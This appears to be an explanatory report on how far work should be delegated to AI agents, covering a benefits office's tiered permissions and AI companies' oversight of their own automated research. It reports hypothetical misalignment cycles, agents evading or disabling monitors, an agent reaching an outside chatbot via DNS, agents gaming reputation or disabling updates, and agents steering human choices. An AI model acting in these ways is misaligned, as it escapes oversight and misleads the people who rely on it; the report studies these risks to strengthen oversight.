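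Requiring more approvals does not always give people more control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may start to approve them by habit. Many experienced users of Claude Code switch its approvals off. If the office required approval for every file the agent opened, caseworkers would probably pay less attention to the letters, where a mistake is harder to undo.

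### Expanding delegation by evidence

Under Bara's rules, a task moves up a tier only after a run of work cycles with few enough errors and no critical ones. The recommended minimum is three cycles to reach tier 2, five more to reach tier 3 and eight more to reach tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Someone must also confirm that the team has the capacity for the checks the new tier requires. A single critical error or two consecutive cycles above the permitted error rate is enough to move a task down, and any team member can trigger the change without formal approval.

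This asymmetry is sensible, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and seldom take work back. But the number of cycles is a poor measure of evidence. If reviewers check 20 outputs in each of three cycles and find no critical errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. If they check 2,000 in each cycle and find none, that upper limit falls to about 0.05%. The office should set a minimum number of checked outputs, including enough of the unusual cases in which a serious error is most likely.

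### Events that should reopen the question

A permission that was reasonable in March may be unsafe in June. The office can list in advance the events that require it to reassess a task:

| Event | What may have changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Accuracy and the kinds of error | Run settled claims through the new model before using it |
| An agent gains access to the payment system | The damage one mistake can do | Rate the consequences again and forbid payments until then |
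| Claims rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a week | Review time, from 3.6 to 2.4 minutes a draft | Add reviewers or delegate fewer drafts |
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors | The detection rate behind the limits | Repeat the test and recalculate the limits |

A new model is the hardest of these to handle. Bara treats any system that has never done a type of task as unproven, whatever its general abilities. If the office applied this rule to every new version, a routine update could force caseworkers to calculate entitlements by hand. The office could avoid this by requiring the supplier to keep the old version available while the office tests the new one.

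Some apparent changes will be due to chance. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors in one test and 12 of 50 in the next, their performance may not have changed. A second poor result would be a better reason to reduce delegation permanently, although the office could add reviewers in the meantime. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest waiting periods to stop tasks from passing back and forth. They base the urgency of the response on reversibility. A system can automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but it must stop or call a person if the task is critical and its effects are permanent.

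### Government guidance on agents

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, the first recommendation would keep agents out of all six tasks in the benefits office, including sorting, because every claim contains details of someone's income and household. The advice mainly concerns agents built on language models, so it would not affect an ordinary program that calculates entitlement by fixed rules.

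The agencies also describe how permissions go out of date. In one scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, emails and contracts, and checks the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission for everything it did. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually. This is close to Bara's approach, but without the fixed number of cycles.

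Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is less restrictive. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy, tools and data, and setting checkpoints at which a human must approve an action, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. The benefits office could still use an agent to write to claimants under this framework if it set these limits and checkpoints.

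The government updated the framework in May with advice on automation bias and on agents supplied by other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that it also contains case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others. The case studies are evidence that large companies can follow such recommendations. Finding out whether the recommendations prevent harm would require comparing similar organisations that do and do not follow them.

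### Which rules organisations have tried

| Rule | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by action | In use | Coding agents offer it, but many experienced users switch it off |
| Reserved decisions | In use, in some cases by law | Canada requires a human final decision at higher impact levels, which a token signature could satisfy |
| Reassessment after a change | In use | Canadian departments must update their assessments when a system's functions change; its effect on errors is unknown |
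| Expansion by evidence | In use as trials before deployment | Amsterdam's trial led the city to abandon its model |
| HAIF's matrix and cycle counts | Proposed | An invented example of a software team |
| Dividing tasks until someone can check them | Proposed | No experiments |
| Planned human practice | Proposed | No trial of how much is enough |
| Calculated limits on autonomy | Proposed | Simulations and one reconstructed workflow |

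An office that prefers the better-tried rules could start by requiring approval for irreversible actions and keeping a short list of reserved decisions. Neither rule requires estimating a detection rate first.

### Objections to limits of this kind

Critics could fairly call the thresholds arbitrary, since Bara describes the cycle counts, sampling rates and error limits as reasoned estimates that need testing. Small differences in judgement have large effects. If the office rated the verifiability of fraud flags as medium, because investigators eventually settle each one, the result could move from a ban to tier 1. The matrix also omits seven of the 36 possible combinations of structure, verifiability and capability, such as a highly structured, easily checked task for which the AI system's capability is still emerging.

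But if an office has no written thresholds, each manager sets them by instinct. Writing them down lets other people challenge them. Two people could rate each task separately, one of them from outside the office, such as a welfare adviser. If their ratings put a task in different tiers, the office should use the stricter tier until it has better evidence. It can also derive some thresholds from the harm it is prepared to accept, as with the target of 98% correct decisions.

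People and software can both game the measures. A manager who wants to automate a task can rate its consequences as medium, much as a US agency can remove a high-impact label. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could improve its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The office could create a similar problem by accident if it let software that had earned its record on simple claims handle disputed households. The cyber security agencies give the example of an agent meant to maximise a system's running time that disables security updates to avoid restarts. The office can make gaming harder by having someone outside the team choose the seeded errors and by reporting accuracy separately for each type of claim.

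Task maps also go out of date, since software can change every few weeks. It would help if each permission expired after six months unless its owner renewed it, so that a forgotten one could not last for years. The office would need to warn owners beforehand to keep an expired permission from delaying urgent payments.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that limits on delegation slow work down. Bara advises teams to plan on review taking 30% to 60% of the effort on a tier 2 task, and concedes that some teams will ignore the framework under pressure. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents to skip expensive checks, so they want checks to be mandatory for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions. The cyber security agencies, in a passage TinyFish quotes, also put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency gains.

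In a benefits office, though, a claimant who waits three more weeks for a correct decision may lose her home, just as one who is wrongly refused may. The office should therefore record the delay each limit causes alongside the errors it prevents. It can also exempt minor work. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable tasks with little at stake, the overhead of the full procedure can exceed the value of the task. Rewording a letter about opening hours doesn't need a tier, but a limit on stopping payments is probably worth some delay, particularly if the family continues to receive money while it waits.

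## How AI companies delegate their own research

Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that develop the most capable AI systems also use AI to help build and test later systems. This work is harder to check than the work delegated by the benefits office, which uses software that another organisation built and tested. A caseworker can compare a drafted refusal with a payslip that the software didn't write, whereas an AI company may rely on an earlier model to generate the tests for a new model and summarise the results.

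Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describe a possible "misalignment cycle". A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model helped train its successor, it could pass those goals on, and if it also worked on the safety tests, the company might not notice. Each generation would then be more capable than the last and still misaligned. This scenario is hypothetical, but it explains why people outside these companies want to know how much research they have delegated.

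### From AL0 to AL5

Anthropic reports its delegation on a scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5. The scale comes from a June 2026 article by Denain, Kwon and Ho of the research group Epoch AI. The article also proposed a standard list of AI research tasks. The table describes every level except AL1 and AL2.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
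| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the work | Direct it closely, make the decisions and fit the parts together |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for its own research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Claude as collaborating on about 90% of the work, but that share includes the 26% that Claude leads.

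The increase suggests that researchers now hand over whole tasks where they used to hand over parts. The estimate of its size depends on how accurate the ratings are. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based them on internal records, including Slack messages, and the company acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A model might overstate AI's contribution, or apply a different standard to February's records than to August's.

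A single percentage also doesn't show how the work is distributed. Claude could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, people would only supervise whole lines of research. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a level for each type of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

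OpenAI reports a different measure, the amount of AI agent effort used for every human workday. In November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort per human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This measure counts effort, not results, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much as one that spends a day finding a serious bug. Such numbers can also grow too large to be informative. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need at least 3,500 years, working full-time, to read the text these agents generated.

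### Why the companies delegate

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Some of this work would not otherwise have happened. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

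Anthropic accepts that lines of code exaggerate the productivity gain from AI. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the company from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly to the help it gave researchers rather than to work it did alone.

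These three estimates measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. METR's comes closest to measuring research progress and is the only one from outside the company. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from METR's assessment.

The incentive to delegate grows as less work remains with people. Pistillo and colleagues explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which implies that the steps nobody has accelerated limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did its part instantly, the limit would be:

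greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the original working time that people still provide

If the work people still do takes 10% of the time the research originally took, research can run at most ten times as fast. Handing half of that work to AI raises the limit to 20 times. The remaining human work includes review and approval, which protect against errors. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, and reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. A company that keeps people in review and approval may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

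### Fourteen metrics

Code volume and agent workdays don't measure whether people can still oversee the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to cover what such measures miss. The table groups them by the question each mainly helps answer.

| Question | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Could AI do the research? | AI scores on research tasks; trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams |
| How much of it does AI already do? | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity; the number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing's share of research spending |
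| Is AI progress speeding up? | The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
| Do people need to oversee more, and can they? | Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work, by level of review; real incidents of AI subverting research |
| How much does AI do, and how closely do people oversee it? | AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; AI permission lists |

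Several metrics are useful for answering more than one question. For instance, test scores can show whether AI is improving faster at research that makes models more capable than at research that makes them safer.

Anthropic has published part of one metric, how it divides computing power. In a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, or about 12% counting only research driven by AI. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. METR had planned to verify the safety share, but that check was dropped partway through its assessment, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

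The metric for high-stakes decisions is a staff survey about each decision, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams or whether to release a model. Staff would report whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how people oversaw it. For example, a committee might use a memo written by a model to choose among three training plans written by the same model, then approve the run. The minutes would record a human decision, while the survey would show how much of it AI had prepared. However, the answers are subjective, and staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

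The metric on researchers' time would use tracking software to separate work such as designing experiments from directing agents and reviewing their output. A shift from coding to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. Review time is harder to interpret, because the amount of work to review changes too. If researchers increased review from 10% to 15% of their week (hypothetical shares) while the volume of code grew eightfold, each line of code would get less than a fifth of the review time it used to get.

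An AI company's permission list would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. Companies already make these choices when they set up agents, so they would mostly need to write them down and record any notable exceptions. Like the benefits office's list, it shows only what agents are permitted to do, so it would be more useful alongside the decision survey. If the list requires human approval for every training run, but the survey shows that people almost always adopt the agents' proposals unchanged, the approval may be a formality.

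Most of the 14 metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and they might barely reflect the most important change. Suppose AI does everything except choose research directions, and all other work has to wait for that choice. Delegating that choice too could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the measurements. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results.

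### Execution, review and decision-making

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of AI research into execution, review and decision-making. They consider the delegation of execution almost complete at the leading companies, where agents write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply some of the feedback that shapes a model's behaviour. AI is rapidly taking over review. Decision-making, which includes choosing what to study and authorising consequential steps, has been delegated the least.

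Anthropic's results show why companies delegated execution first. The company regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The task's goal and measure of success are clear in advance, which is seldom true when researchers decide what to study.

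In a more open-ended project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

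Anthropic also tested research judgement using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when people had gone wrong, and another Claude model judged the answers, these figures don't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

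In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from Claude's 26% share that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment to AI. The figure doesn't support this, because people still approve the results of work at AL4. They acknowledge later in the report that people still control consequential decisions about whether to proceed.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues have stronger evidence about review. At Anthropic, an AI monitor reads records of what agents have done, called transcripts, and flags about 100,000 a week. Raj and Mint both report this number and add that about 50 of the flagged transcripts reach a person. Since the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues can estimate the total:

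| | One flag per thousand | Two flags per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts flagged in a week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All transcripts in a week | 100 million | 50 million |
| Transcripts that people review | 50 | 50 |
| Share that people review | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

By this estimate, people review at most about one transcript in a million. As a rough check, Anthropic also reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the same platform at any one time in August. To produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each agent would have to complete one every three to six minutes on average, which is plausible if many of the jobs are short.

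Pistillo and colleagues' headline figure of less than 0.01% is higher because it also covers OpenAI, whose reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to human review.

The Anthropic estimate covers a single monitoring channel on the company's most-used internal platform. It leaves out engineers who review code changes before merging them and researchers who supervise an agent and approve its results, so people may still be checking the rest of Claude's work.

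This channel may still be adequate despite the tiny share reviewed, since 50 well-chosen transcripts could include most of the serious cases. That depends on the automated filters and summaries that reduce 100,000 flagged transcripts to 50. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps. The company could check a random sample of the other 99,950 flagged transcripts to estimate how many serious cases the filters miss.

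Open-source AI projects provide some evidence on ordinary code review, because outsiders can see it there. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares the first quarter of 2024 with quarters up to mid-2026. Regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower where AI use was detectable, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, the human review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

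Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for the others. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer corrections. Review inside AI companies may differ because their code is private and their staff use AI more heavily.

### What AI adds to oversight

Delegation can also strengthen oversight. On Anthropic's main internal platform, every agent action passes through a monitor before it takes effect. The company analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from August, more than people could have checked, and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Chan and colleagues add that constant monitoring is feasible for agents, though it would be impractical or unacceptable for human researchers.

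AI can find errors that people miss. Anthropic has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and a test on past changes found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier Claude.ai incidents before they affected users if it had reviewed every change at the time. This is good evidence that automated review adds to human review, though a full assessment would need to count false alarms. The test involved ordinary bugs, and a flaw that an agent deliberately hid might be harder to catch. AI monitors can also have gaps in coverage, share blind spots with the agents they watch, or be disabled by an agent.

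Automation can also free up time for review, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies may use that time to make their models more capable, which would create more to oversee.

### Stopping an agent and reserving decisions

A correct flag is of little use unless somebody acts on it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies measure the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to remedy. Their example is an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent used the internet's domain name system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

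Many flags at once could lengthen these delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags for human review, a team reviewing 50 a week would take almost two years. A company could add reviewers in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues are unsure whether it could keep up. They want governments to treat a sharp increase in response time as a warning. They also recommend seeded-error tests that include the human reviewers, because companies have so far published tests only of their AI monitors.

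On decision-making, they propose that companies disclose how much computing power agents may use for their own experiments and which decisions are reserved for people, which might include starting large training runs, deploying a model internally and shutting agents down. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. Epoch AI's list of research tasks is an incomplete guide to such decisions, since it includes choosing the next experiment but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

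A decision reserved for people can still become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. The figure alone doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway. To test people's judgement directly, a company could mix deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones. Pistillo and colleagues would also require the company to disclose any reserved decision that an agent made itself. They want CAISSI, a US standards centre for advanced AI, to develop these measures into a minimum reporting standard.

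### Testing whether researchers understand the work

A researcher can approve an agent's work promptly without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of "leads" requires people to approve outputs but not to understand them. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it.

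Suppose a researcher directs hundreds of agents to change how a company trains its models. Auditors study the code, experiments and records, then call a meeting at short notice, perhaps for 90 minutes. The researcher and her colleagues have to explain how the change works, why they made it, how it can fail and what the results showed. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. For each important part of the work, at least one of them must understand it and must have understood it at the time. They don't have to explain the inner causes of the model's behaviour, because researchers in the field often don't know them.

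The team can pass, fail, or pass on condition that it fills certain gaps by a deadline. After a failure, the company must pause internal and external releases of any system that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, the company could have to suspend all of the unit's releases and withdraw recent ones.

Bodkin and colleagues want a threshold because existing metrics don't show when automation has gone too far. If Claude's share of leading work rose from 26% to 40%, Anthropic could not tell from the scale whether to stop. The conditions companies have set for pausing mostly concern what a model can do or how it behaves. A threshold for understanding would commit a company before a delayed release gave it a reason to excuse a gap in understanding.

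The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and a 99% chance would require 90 audits. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than occasional lapses. To find occasional lapses, auditors would also look for warning signs, such as a large change that people barely discussed.

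The pass-or-fail threshold is less precise than it appears, because the auditors must judge which gaps are critical. They may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Even an honest pass would not make the research safe, because a team could explain its design well and still miss a flaw hidden in one file. Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading rules as immature and propose a pilot in which a failure would not force a pause. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.
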